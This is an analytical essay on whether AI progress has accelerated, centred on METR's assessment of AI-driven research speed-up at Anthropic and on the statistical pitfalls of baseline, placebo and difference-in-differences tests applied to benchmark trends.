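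*The Price of Progress* (2025) found a similar decline in cost, 5- to 10-fold a year, on GPQA Diamond and AIME, including the cost of the extra tokens that reasoning models write. At that rate, a result that takes 30 times the old budget, as in Ord's MATH example, would fall to the old budget in one and a half to two years. Epoch AI warns that the decline may look faster on benchmarks than in real work, because small models trained on the outputs of larger ones do particularly well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

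Falling prices do not show that the original gain was cheap. METR's trend follows the best models when they are new, and each may again need a large budget. Epoch AI's argument implies a limit on how long it takes before people can afford to use a capability. If a model costs 2.9 times as much as a person at first, as Ord's figure for o3 implies, a 5- to 10-fold annual price decline would bring its cost down to the person's in six to eight months.

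Ord had already allowed for such a delay, but he expects it to grow, so that practical uses fall further behind METR's trend over time. That would happen if each new frontier model cost a larger multiple of the human wage than the one before. If the multiple stayed the same, the delay would stay at a few months, and practical uses would advance as fast as METR's trend. METR could help settle this by publishing the smallest budget at which each frontier model since 2023 reaches its full time horizon.

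## Is AI itself speeding up AI research?

AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but the public evidence that the company sped up is much stronger than the public evidence that AI was the cause. On Anthropic's own index, its models have improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI systems that help with research. However, most of the evidence that persuaded METR is secret, and the public scores fit another explanation about as well: large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) produced gains a year later at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

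### The bend at Mythos

Anthropic ran its own baseline test in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical document it published with the model's announcement in April 2026. It used the AECI, its version of the ECI, which adds internal benchmarks, so AECI values are not comparable with public ECI values. Anthropic followed the best score among its own models and tried three break dates, which gave slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

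A range that wide is normal when one model supplies most of the evidence. Mythos scored 5.8 points above the old trend. If the old rate was b points a year and the trend changed m years before Mythos, a line drawn from the break to Mythos gives

slope ratio = 1 + 5.8/(b·m)

If b is 15 points a year, roughly what later estimates imply, the ratio is 1.8 for a break six months before Mythos and 3.3 for a break two months before, although the model's score is the same in both cases. Anthropic also repeated its fit using only the data available at each past release. This helps guard against hindsight, because a method that kept producing bends that later disappeared would deserve little trust.

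Anthropic denied that AI had caused the bend. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. Several major research contributions that staff credited to Mythos in its first weeks of internal use turned out to be smaller than they had seemed. In a survey, staff estimated that their productivity had risen about fourfold on average. Anthropic considered this far too little to double the pace of research, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Mythos also did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially the senior ones.

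The interviews are the best of this evidence because they are about the actual advances. They also fit the timeline, since Mythos could not have helped much with research that was finished before it existed. But Anthropic did not say what the advances were, so nobody outside the company can check what the researchers said. A researcher who had the key idea may also forget how much an AI model helped with the code that tested it.

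The survey argument rules out less than it seems to, because Anthropic asked whether AI could have doubled the pace. A 30% gain would fall short of that but still explain a good part of a slope ratio of 1.86. Whether Mythos could replace senior researchers matters even less, because a tool can make a team much faster without replacing anyone.

### A jump or a new slope?

Claude Opus 4.7, the smaller model that followed Mythos, scored only about 1 point above the old trend, which made Mythos look like a one-off. Todd noted that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may simply have caught up. But the test tracks the best score, so a smaller model's result could not show that the frontier had returned to its old rate of progress.

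Later releases made a one-off jump harder to defend. Anthropic's estimate was at least 1.5 times the old pace in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, according to thezvi, and about 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR then reported 1.9. Its figure is higher than the Haiku one because it includes models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three of these finished training between July and October 2026, and METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

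The unreleased models matter because a jump and a slope change predicted nearly the same score for Mythos. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the new trend as 29 points a year, so if that is 1.9 times the old trend, the old trend was about 15. If the rate rose by 14 points a year in October 2025, the frontier should have been about 7 points above the old trend by April 2026. Mythos was 5.8 points above it. By October 2026, the slope change predicts a gap of 14 points, while a jump with no change of slope still predicts 5.8. The two predictions are now far enough apart to test, although the comparison is rough because Anthropic in April and METR in November may not have fitted the old trend to the same data.

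A combination of a jump and a faster trend remains possible. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the points well. dprkay thinks METR's argument rules out a jump alone but not this combination. thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue for a single step at Mythos.

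The new models also add less information than the same number of independent models would. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each have the same date as a public model, and dprkay infers that each pair came from the same original training. The scores within each pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new rate. If dprkay is right, each pair is closer to one observation than to two, and treating all the models as independent would give too narrow a range for the slope.

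### What METR was allowed to see

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, past data on the efficiency of pretraining and RL, internal surveys, counts of merged code, and records linking progress to particular staff members. METR also held about fifteen interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it thought too sensitive.

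METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything not already public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster. He promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

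Because of the redactions, readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's team also had reason to expect a different result, writing in its summary of the findings that a clear acceleration would be surprising because research tends to get harder and progress has depended on growing compute. Most of the staff on the project now believe that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, but they still disagree among themselves.

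METR has also been willing to contradict Anthropic. After comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, it said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR gives two ranges for the speed-up. The AECI slope since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier slope, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff also judge, more broadly, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. thezvi calls this second range a confidence interval, but it was not calculated with a formula.

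The claims rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| METR's conclusion | What supports it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| AECI rose 1.9 times as fast | Anthropic's benchmark scores | The published chart, but not the internal tests behind it |
| Faster growth in training compute was not the cause | Anthropic's compute records | Almost nothing |
| AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up | Interviews, surveys and internal data, much of it redacted | Almost nothing |

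The slope supports only the first conclusion, since it would look the same whatever had made the line steeper.

### What 80% of a doubling means

METR's figure of 80%, which Infobae reports as highly uncertain, applies to the speed-up and not to all of Anthropic's progress. Suppose that the pace has exactly doubled. If the causes add together, the extra progress equals the old rate, and AI supplies 0.8 of it. AI alone would then have raised the pace to

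1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times the old rate

If the causes multiply, each one's share has to be taken on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The other causes would then account for a factor of 1.15, since 1.74 × 1.15 gives the full doubling. The choice between adding and multiplying matters little compared with the uncertainty in the total speedup. If Anthropic has sped up by 1.3 times, AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.2 by either method. If it has sped up by 3 times, the factor is 2.6 by addition or 2.4 by multiplication.

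None of these numbers measures AI's full effect on Anthropic's research, because staff were already using AI tools before October 2025 and the old rate includes whatever those tools contributed.

The 80% figure also applies only to October 2026. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. This makes the claim harder to test, because AI would have replaced something else as the main cause after the acceleration began.

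A made-up example shows what such a handover requires. Suppose AI and the other causes each supplied 7 of the extra 14 points a year in late 2025. If AI's share then rose to 80% while the total stayed at 14, the other causes must have shrunk to under 3 points. If the other causes had stayed at 7 points, the total extra would have had to reach 35 points a year for AI's share to be 80%. Anthropic's frontier would now be climbing at more than three times its old rate. That is above the top of METR's range, so on these numbers the other causes shrank.

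They may well have done, if they were one-off gains such as a larger model. But a straight line fitted to everything after October 2025 averages over the handover, so it cannot show that the handover happened. METR may have seen the evidence in the records of who and what produced each improvement, but readers of the public version have not.

### Did RL pay off late at Anthropic?

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, responded to METR's assessment with an explanation that needs no help from AI researchers. The 2024 speed-up in the whole field was really a speed-up at OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models and then held the frontier for a while. Anthropic's models did not speed up that year. Their break came in late 2025, is visible on the public ECI, and is about the same size as OpenAI's. Each company therefore sped up once, by about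 two times, and the field never became four times as fast as its original trend. Perhaps Anthropic's break was the same RL speed-up, a year or more later.

The argument uses OpenAI, whose researchers also have capable coding agents, as something close to a control group. If agents had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, one would expect a second bend at OpenAI, but nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line there since 2024. The field as a whole has not doubled its pace again either. The best ECI score rose only slightly faster in the year to September 2026 than in the year before.

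The comparison is imperfect because the public ECI omits unreleased models, and including such models raised Anthropic's ratio from 1.7 to 1.9. OpenAI may also have used its agents less effectively, or an older source of its progress may have run out just as agents began to help.

METR ruled out training compute, but that does not settle the matter, because a company can move compute from pretraining to RL without making the total grow any faster. METR saw compute figures for each kind of training, so it may have checked for such a shift, but its public conclusion is about the growth of training compute and would be true whether or not RL's share had risen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, came out in February 2025, so the late arrival would have to be large-scale RL, not the method itself.

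RL probably does explain some of what happened in late 2025, and METR's account is consistent with this. The two explanations differ more in what they predict will happen next. If RL arrived late, Anthropic's trend should stay roughly straight at its new slope, as nostalgebraist says OpenAI's did. If better models are making research faster, the trend should keep getting steeper with each generation. METR thinks it may have underestimated the acceleration, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have recently risen again. That favours AI assistance, but METR has not made public which growth rates it means.

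The size of the measured speed-up also depends on which models are included. The slope ratio falls to about 1.4 when other companies' models are added. This fits nostalgebraist's account, because a baseline that includes OpenAI after 2024 already contains one speed-up. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 20 points a year instead of 15, the current pace of 29 is 1.45 times as fast, not 1.9. With the lower ratio, Anthropic's models still improved by the same amount in 2026, but less of that improvement needs a new cause.

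### What staff believe about their own speed

Anthropic's staff report gains far larger than a doubling. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that in October 2026 they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports this figure as the average, but Infobae reports it as the maximum. According to The Indian Express, it is twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, which would make the earlier figure about six.

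METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

People can also be wrong about whether AI saves them time at all. METR ran a randomised trial in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. The developers believed AI had cut their working time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with it, as Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports.

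That slowdown no longer describes current tools. In a February 2026 follow-up, METR (2026) concluded that its new estimate was probably a lower bound on AI's benefit, because some developers had held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most and the study lacked data on the most active users. The earlier trial is still a good reason to distrust the size of self-reported gains, even though some gain is now likely.

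Another survey shows one way the numbers become inflated. In May, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. Respondents said that AI made them about three times as fast but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. One possible reason is that people take on extra tasks because AI does them quickly, such as making a chart that nobody would otherwise have made. Such tasks get done very fast but may do little to advance the research.

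Even an accurate productivity figure would need converting into research progress. Anthropic offered a conversion in April when it estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the fourfold one its staff reported. Suppose that progress speeds up by the productivity gain u raised to some fixed power λ:

speed-up in progress = u^λ

For a gain of 40 to produce a doubling, λ has to be about 0.19. The reported gains then convert as follows:

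| Model in use | Self-reported productivity gain | Implied speed-up in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 times | 1.3 times |
| Mythos 5, mid-2026 | about 6 times | 1.4 times |
| Best internal model, October 2026 | about 12 times | 1.6 times |

These speed-ups are relative to working without any AI. METR's 1.74 to 1.8 is relative to a period when staff already used it, so the gap between the surveys and METR's estimate is wider than it appears in the table. But raising λ to 0.28 would turn a twelvefold gain into a doubling, and nobody has measured λ well enough to choose between the two values. METR says the interviews and surveys are "consistent with" AI having doubled the pace, but they are also consistent with a much smaller speed-up.

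### A baseline test on code

Anthropic has tracked how much of each contributor's code it merges, or accepts into its shared software. These counts don't depend on what anyone remembers or believes. The amount was flat from 2021 to 2024 and has climbed since 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the daily amount per contributor was eight times the 2021–2024 level.

AI assistance is supposed to speed up coding, which speeds up research, which speeds up the improvement of models. Comparing code output with its earlier baseline tests the first of these steps. The code series has a far better pre-period than the AECI, because its four flat years make it hard to argue that output was already rising. The order of events also fits, since code output began to rise before the AECI trend bent in October 2025. A change in what staff choose to merge could explain part of the eightfold rise, but it is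 hard to think of anything besides AI that could explain most of it.

Kwa (2026) estimated what the rise implies for the second link. Assuming that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025, Kwa found that each of several standard economic models implied that a researcher's total output had more than doubled. Other METR staff dispute this analysis.

A simple model of this kind shows how such a result arises. In it, research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, with code given a weight a between 0 and 1. If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^a. Output therefore doubles if the weight is one third, and rises by a factor of about 2.8 if it is one half.

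Both figures fall if the new code is worth less. AI agents can write long programs where a person would have written short ones, and they make it easy to produce tests and tools of marginal use. If eight lines now do the work four used to do, the figures become 1.6 and 2 with the same weights. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on Kwa's assumption about quality, which a count of merged lines cannot verify.

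The last link, from more code to faster AI progress, is weaker still. More code does not provide more chips for experiments or show which experiments are worth running. Under Anthropic's April conversion, doubling each researcher's output would speed up progress by only 14%. That conversion may be too pessimistic, but inferring a twofold rise in the pace of AI progress from an eightfold rise in code requires a conversion rate that the code series doesn't contain.

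### Tasks that are hard to grade

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks because the AECI consists largely of tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. RL also works well on such tasks, so scores may rise faster than the models' usefulness in ordinary research. But METR also reports that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks benchmarks badly exaggerate AI progress. In September 2026 he argued that OpenAI's results on its own research tasks were flat and showed no sign of an intelligence explosion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he extends the argument with newer figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizons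 had implied. Naam explains the gap by saying that real work is messy and that benchmark designers pick tasks with clear answers.

Naam gives good evidence against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to a model. The evidence against an acceleration is weaker, because Naam compares OpenAI's rate with a forecast, not an earlier rate. Growth can fall short of an ambitious forecast and still be twice as fast as a year before. Four months of data is also too little to reveal a change in slope.

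The argument also does not cover Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, as Naam acknowledges. METR's conclusion and Naam's could both be right if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast on tasks that a computer can grade but much more slowly on the work its researchers find hardest to specify. Anthropic could test this by giving each of its models since 2024 the same set of real research assignments and having experienced staff grade the results without knowing which model produced them.

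## When does a baseline test give the wrong answer?

A baseline test most often gives the wrong answer because of the baseline. On the ECI, starting the pre-period fifteen months later raises the measured speed-up from 1.5 times to 4.5 times, although the data after the break are the same. The test can also mislead when there are too few models, the dates are wrong, more than one driver changes, or a point on the scale represents different amounts of progress at different levels. Depending on the error, the test can show a speed-up that never happened or hide a driver that mattered a great deal.

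### Where the baseline starts

Take the rate of progress up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130.0 in June 2024, shortly before the first reasoning models. With the scores from Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis, the answer depends heavily on the starting model:

| Starting model | Score | Points a year up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Speed-up if the later rate is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 104.0 | 10.3 | 1.5 times |
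| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 118.6 | 5.0 | 3.0 times |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 times |

Epoch AI's own baseline is a line fitted to all the early record-holders instead of two endpoints. It rises about 8 points a year, which gives a speed-up of 1.9 times.

GPT-4 makes a poor starting point because it was so good for its time, about three points above the trend line that Epoch AI later drew for non-reasoning models. Starting that high lowers a slope measured over fifteen months by about 2.5 points a year. Ending at a weak moment also lowers the slope. A window from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 would give a baseline of 0.8 points a year and an implausible nineteenfold speed-up.

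A longer window averages out such accidents, but the oldest data may come from a different process. *Pre-test with Caution* (Roth, 2022), a paper on how economists check their baselines, gives the example of a study of COVID-19 cases, where trends from before 2019 would be of little use. The early ECI has a milder version of this problem. Its steep climb from Gopher to GPT-3.5 is based on a few models with very imprecise scores, from a time when companies were only starting to turn language models into products.

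The best protection is to choose the window by a rule before looking at the scores, then publish the slope ratio for every other reasonable starting point. The ratio is above 1 in every row of the table, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size. METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic calls for the same caution, because it falls to about 1.4 when the baseline includes other companies' models.

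### Too few models

Even a well-chosen window may contain too few models to measure a slope. The standard error of a slope is

s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where s is the typical error in a score, t is each model's release date in years, and t̄ is the average date. The 90% range for Claude 3 Opus, 122 to 129, corresponds to an error of about 2 points. With four models spread evenly over a year, the sum under the root is 0.56, and the slope has an error of 2.7 points a year.

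When one such year before the break is compared with one after it, the errors in the two slopes combine to 3.8 points a year. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% risk of a false alarm, which requires a change about 2.8 times the error, or 10.6 points a year. The measured speed-up on the ECI is 7 points a year, so this test would miss it slightly more often than not.

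| Before and after the break | Error of each slope | Smallest change detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a change of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 models over one year | 2.7 | 10.6 | 46% |
| 8 models over one year | 2.2 | 8.6 | 63% |
| 8 models over two years | 1.1 | 4.3 | over 99% |

Spreading the same eight models over two years instead of one makes a speed-up much easier to detect, while doubling the number of models within the year helps only a little. These figures assume that the analyst already knows the size of the noise. Estimating it from eight points would make small changes even harder to detect. If a short series such as WeirdML V2 shows no speed-up, that is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

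Tracking only the record-holders adds another error, because a model is more likely to take the record if its score came out too high. Suppose several models are equally capable and each score has an independent error of 2 points. The best score among five models will be about 2.3 points too high on average, and the best among twenty about 3.7. If the number of these models rises from five to twenty, the record will rise by about 1.4 points on average even though no model is better.

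### Why passing a check can make things worse

Economists have studied these problems most closely in difference-in-differences, a design that compares the change in a group that received a treatment with the change in one that didn't. An AI version might compare tasks that companies train on heavily with RL to tasks that they don't. The design assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. Researchers usually check whether the groups followed the same trend before the treatment, and proceed if they find no statistically significant difference in their trends.

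Roth tested this habit with simulations based on 12 published studies, adding a steady drift between the groups. When the drift was large enough for the check to detect it 80% of the time, it often produced a false effect about as large as the one the study reported. When the check would detect the drift half the time, the 95% confidence interval in the worst case contained the true effect only 24% of the time. Roth acknowledges that the sample may overrepresent weak checks, because journals may prefer papers whose checks look clean.

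More surprisingly, the error was usually larger in the simulated data sets that passed. This can happen because the check and the estimate of RL's effect share a measurement. Suppose RL-trained tasks were already pulling ahead of other tasks by 3 points a year for some unrelated reason, and RL itself added nothing. The check compares the gap in 2023 with the gap in 2022, and the estimate compares 2024 with 2023. If noise makes the measured 2023 gap 2 points too small, the earlier drift appears to be 1 point instead of 3, so the data are more likely to pass the check. The same noise raises the estimate of RL's effect from 3 points to 5.

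If each year's gap has an error of 2 points, the check misses this drift 81% of the time. In those cases the false effect averages 3.5 points, compared with 3 points without a check.

Checking whether trends were parallel beforehand is still useful, but it doesn't catch every false finding. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) simulated a steady drift with no real effect and found that researchers would wrongly report an effect 72% of the time. Among the data sets that passed a check, the rate fell to 25%, still five times the nominal 5%. And as *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out, even trends that were parallel beforehand may not stay parallel afterwards.

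### How far could the baseline have drifted?

Alyssa Bilinski and Laura Hatfield propose a stricter check, which Roth describes as examining how large a drift the data can rule out. A researcher has to show that any earlier drift was too small to matter, not just fail to find one. This is hard with only four models a year. Suppose an analyst compares two years before a driver arrived and finds exactly the same slope in both. With an error of 3.8 points a year, the analyst still can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, that progress had already sped up by 6 points a year, which is nearly all of the speed-up the driver is supposed to explain.

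*Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) develops tests of this kind and applies them to data from Di Tella and Schargrodsky's 2004 study of policing and car theft. The tests cast doubt on the study's estimated effects, which might have come from differences in trend that the traditional check could not detect.

Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace a pass-or-fail check with a limit on how far the baseline may depart from its old path after the break. They then work out which conclusions hold within that limit. In one version, the slope may change by at most M from one period to the next, so setting M to zero means that the old trend continues exactly. In another, changes in slope after the break may be at most m times as large as the largest change before it.

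They designed the method for comparisons between groups, but the reasoning also suits a single trend. Here are the yearly gains in the ECI record around Epoch AI's break date:

| Year ending 8 April | Gain in the record |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 7.2 points |
| 2024 | 0.8 points |
| 2025 | 15.7 points |

Before the break, the yearly gain changed once, by 6.4 points. If m is 1, the gain in the last year could have risen from 0.8 to 7.2 points without any new driver, which leaves 8.5 points to explain. Explaining the whole gain without a new driver requires m to be at least 2.3, which would mean that the baseline had suddenly become more than twice as erratic.

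This is moderately good evidence that something new happened, but it depends on which pre-period we choose. If the pre-period also included the burst between Gopher and GPT-3.5, even an m of 1 would allow nearly any later rate. The full method would give even wider limits because it also accounts for errors in the scores, which this sketch ignores.

### When the scale stretches

A steady trend on one scale can bend on another. Suppose the best model starts three units below the difficulty of a benchmark and gains exactly one unit of capability a year. With the logistic curve behind the ECI and a slope of 1, its scores would be:

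| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability minus difficulty | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

The score rises by 7 points in the first year and 15 in the second. A driver that arrived at the end of year 1 would seem to have doubled the rate of progress, while one that arrived at the end of year 4 would seem to have slowed it.

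The ECI is meant to undo this bending by assuming that every benchmark follows the same kind of S-shaped curve. If some follow a different one, parts of the index will be stretched, and stretching only the upper part raises the slope ratio. For stretching to explain the whole speed-up that Epoch AI found, the same real improvement would have to add about 1.85 times as many points to recent models' scores as to earlier models' scores.

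That would be a large distortion, but the benchmarks did change around 2024. Many of the newer ones test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. If they separate recent models more sharply than older benchmarks did, and the fitting method doesn't fully correct for this, the index will climb faster after 2024 for reasons that have little to do with general capability.

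The trend in METR's time horizons could steepen for a similar reason. The task suite combines very short software actions with much longer tasks, and by about 2024 the frontier had moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look faster after that move. Both measures would then show a speed-up in 2024 because of how researchers built them.

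At the false-positive rate in Ho and colleagues' simulations, detecting a speed-up on one measure multiplies the odds that it is real by at most 2.6. Detecting it on a second measure would raise that limit to almost 7 if the two measures' errors were independent, but would add nothing if both measures were wrong in the same cases. The ECI and METR's horizons probably fall somewhere in between, since they use different tasks but test many of the same models.

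Researchers could get more independent evidence by randomly splitting the benchmarks into two groups, fitting an index to each, and checking whether both indexes bend. They could also refit the index using only benchmarks that existed before 2024. Many of those are now too easy, but they should still work for the first few months after the break, when the dates are most disputed.

### Dates that are off by a few months

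Companies finish training a model some months before they release it. If the delay is always five months, the break appears five months late but the slopes are unaffected. A changing delay can distort the slopes. Suppose capability grows by 8 points a year and companies cut the delay from eight months to four over one year. That year's releases cover sixteen months of progress, so the frontier gains 10.7 points and appears to speed up by a third, before the annual gain returns to 8 points the next year.

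Companies also use new methods for a while before disclosing them. A company might start using a technique in October 2023, release a better model in March 2024, and describe the technique only in September. An outsider who dates the technique by its announcement will think it came six months after the improvement it caused, and will wrongly reject it as the cause.

Slow adoption makes the break look late instead. If a driver's effect grows over 12 months to an extra 7 points a year, the frontier curves upwards gradually, and two straight lines fitted to it will meet about six months after the effect began. Something that arrived during those six months could pass the timing test even though the speed-up had already started.

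Sometimes a date in the data is wrong or doubtful. Epoch AI's December analysis gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and a date of May 2024, which makes it one of the 17 record-holders used to fit the break. But the table that Epoch AI published in September 2026 lists two versions of the model, one from May with a score of 127.2 and one from 24 September with 132.7. The December score therefore probably belongs to the later version, which came out after the first reasoning models. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet takes the record in June 2024 instead, the same fit moves the best break date five weeks, from 8 April to about 13 May, and the slope ratio rises from 1.85 to almost 2. This doesn't overturn the result, but the break date is less precise than an exact day might suggest.

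These errors make the fitted break date more uncertain, so a driver must arrive even later to clearly fail the timing test.

### When one driver replaces another

A new driver can matter even when the trend stays straight. Suppose an old driver is running out and adds 10, 8, 6 and 4 points in successive years, while a new one adds 0, 2, 4 and 6. The frontier gains 10 points every year, so the slope ratio is 1 and the baseline test shows no speed-up to attribute to the new driver. But without the new driver, the frontier would have gained only 4 points in the fourth year.

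The test correctly shows that progress did not speed up, but that doesn't mean the new driver did nothing. The old rate of progress is no longer a good guess at what would have happened without the new driver.

To notice that one driver of progress has replaced another, researchers have to measure the old driver separately and predict how much it should fade. If the trend stays straight despite a predicted slowdown, that is evidence that something else took over, but the evidence is only as reliable as the prediction. Epoch AI forecast a slowdown for RL that did not appear. Another driver may have taken over, or the forecast may have been wrong.

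### Dividing the credit

Drivers may also need each other. Imagine that a company can train four versions of a model, with or without a new training method and with or without extra compute:

| | Old amount of compute | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 130 | 135 |
| New method | 133 | 145 |

Together, the two changes add 15 points. If the company introduces the method first, the method adds 3 points and the compute then adds 12. If it introduces the compute first, the compute adds 5 points and the method then adds 10. The method's share of the gain is 20% or 67%, depending on the order, and neither order is more correct. Ord's split between RL and longer reasoning depends on the order in the same way.

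Shapley averaging, which comes from game theory, averages each change's contribution over every possible order. The method is credited with (3 + 10)/2, or 6.5 points, and the compute with (12 + 5)/2, or 8.5. Splitting the shared gain evenly gives the same result. The changes add 3 and 5 points separately, and another 7 points appear only when both are present, so each change is credited with its separate contribution plus half of the 7.

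The averages are a reasonable convention for summarizing how much each driver contributed to past progress. They always add up to the total, they don't depend on anyone's choice of order, and a driver that never adds anything gets zero.

But they don't measure how much progress would be lost without one of the drivers, which is what people usually care about. Removing the method would reduce the gain by 10 points, not 6.5, and removing the extra compute would reduce it by 12, not 8.5. These losses add up to 22 points, more than the total gain, because each includes the 7 shared points. A government that wanted to know the effect of limiting compute would need the 12-point figure.

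The shares also depend on how researchers list the drivers. Suppose the extra compute consists of more chips and longer training runs, and neither helps without the other. If researchers count them as two drivers, the 7 shared points are split three ways instead of two. The method's share falls from 6.5 points to 5.3, although the model and its training are the same.

Shapley averaging needs a score for every combination of drivers, so two drivers require four versions of the model and five require 32. A company has usually trained only one of these versions at full size. Historical data can't fill in the missing scores, because companies have generally introduced compute, data and methods together, so most of the combinations never existed.

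### Placebo dates

A placebo date is a date on which nothing relevant happened. Researchers run the whole test as if the driver had arrived then, using only data from before its real arrival. If the test often finds large changes on such dates, a large change on the real date is weak evidence that the driver had an effect.

The ECI does not do well in a placebo test. With a placebo date of 8 April 2023 and one year of data on each side, the rate of progress falls from 7.2 points a year to 0.8. That drop of 6.4 is nearly as large as the 7-point speed-up in Epoch AI's fit, though in the opposite direction. Evidently the frontier's yearly gains can change a lot without a known new cause.

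One placebo date can't show how often the test gives a false alarm. To claim a false-alarm rate of 5%, researchers would need at least 19 placebo results, all smaller than the real one. Windows that share most of their models don't count as separate results, and the frontier's pre-period is far too short to provide enough separate ones. Simulated frontiers are again more practical, though the result depends on how well the researchers have guessed the noise.

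### Comparison groups

A comparison group helps with a problem that placebo dates can't address, which is a second cause that arrives at the same time as the driver. The estimated effect is

change in slope for the affected group − change in slope for the comparison group

If progress rises from 8 to 15 points a year on tasks that companies target with RL and from 8 to 11 on other tasks, the estimated effect of RL on the targeted tasks is 7 − 3 = 4 points a year. This assumes that RL did nothing for the other tasks. If RL added 7 points a year to the targeted tasks and the skills carried over to the others, adding 3 there, the data would be the same but the true effect on the targeted tasks would be 7.

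In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, the highest score among non-reasoning models rose by 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 11 points a year up to GPT-4.5. If reasoning models had no influence on these models, something else caused most of the field's speed-up. But some of the later non-reasoning models may have learned from reasoning models' outputs, so they aren't a clean comparison group. Rival companies aren't one either, because they learn from one another in much the same way.

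*Pre-Event Trends in the Panel Event-Study Design* (Freyaldenhoven, Hansen and Shapiro, 2019) describes a way to correct for unwanted influences when the baseline was already changing before the treatment. It uses an additional measurement that responds to those influences but not to the treatment. For RL, a suitable measurement might be how well each model predicts unseen text before any RL begins. Larger training runs and better web data should improve it, but RL on that model cannot. If this measurement also improved faster in 2024, RL is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The measurement wouldn't be perfect, since text written by earlier RL-trained models could end up in the training data.

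### Doses and experiments

If a driver causes progress, more of it should usually bring more progress. Researchers could compare companies by how much compute they used for RL, or tasks by how much RL training covered them, and see whether the rate of progress changed most where there was the most RL. This test is more demanding than a before-and-after comparison, because a coincidence would have to match the whole pattern of RL use across companies or tasks. But the companies that use the most compute for RL probably also have the best data and researchers, so the comparison should control for those as far as possible. A larger obstacle is that companies rarely publish how much RL they use.

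An experiment that removes one driver gives the clearest answer. A company trains the same model twice, once with the driver and once without, and compares the scores. This experiment needs no pre-period, break date or assumption about how the trend would have continued. If the company trains all four versions in the earlier table, it also learns how much of the gain depends on both drivers together.

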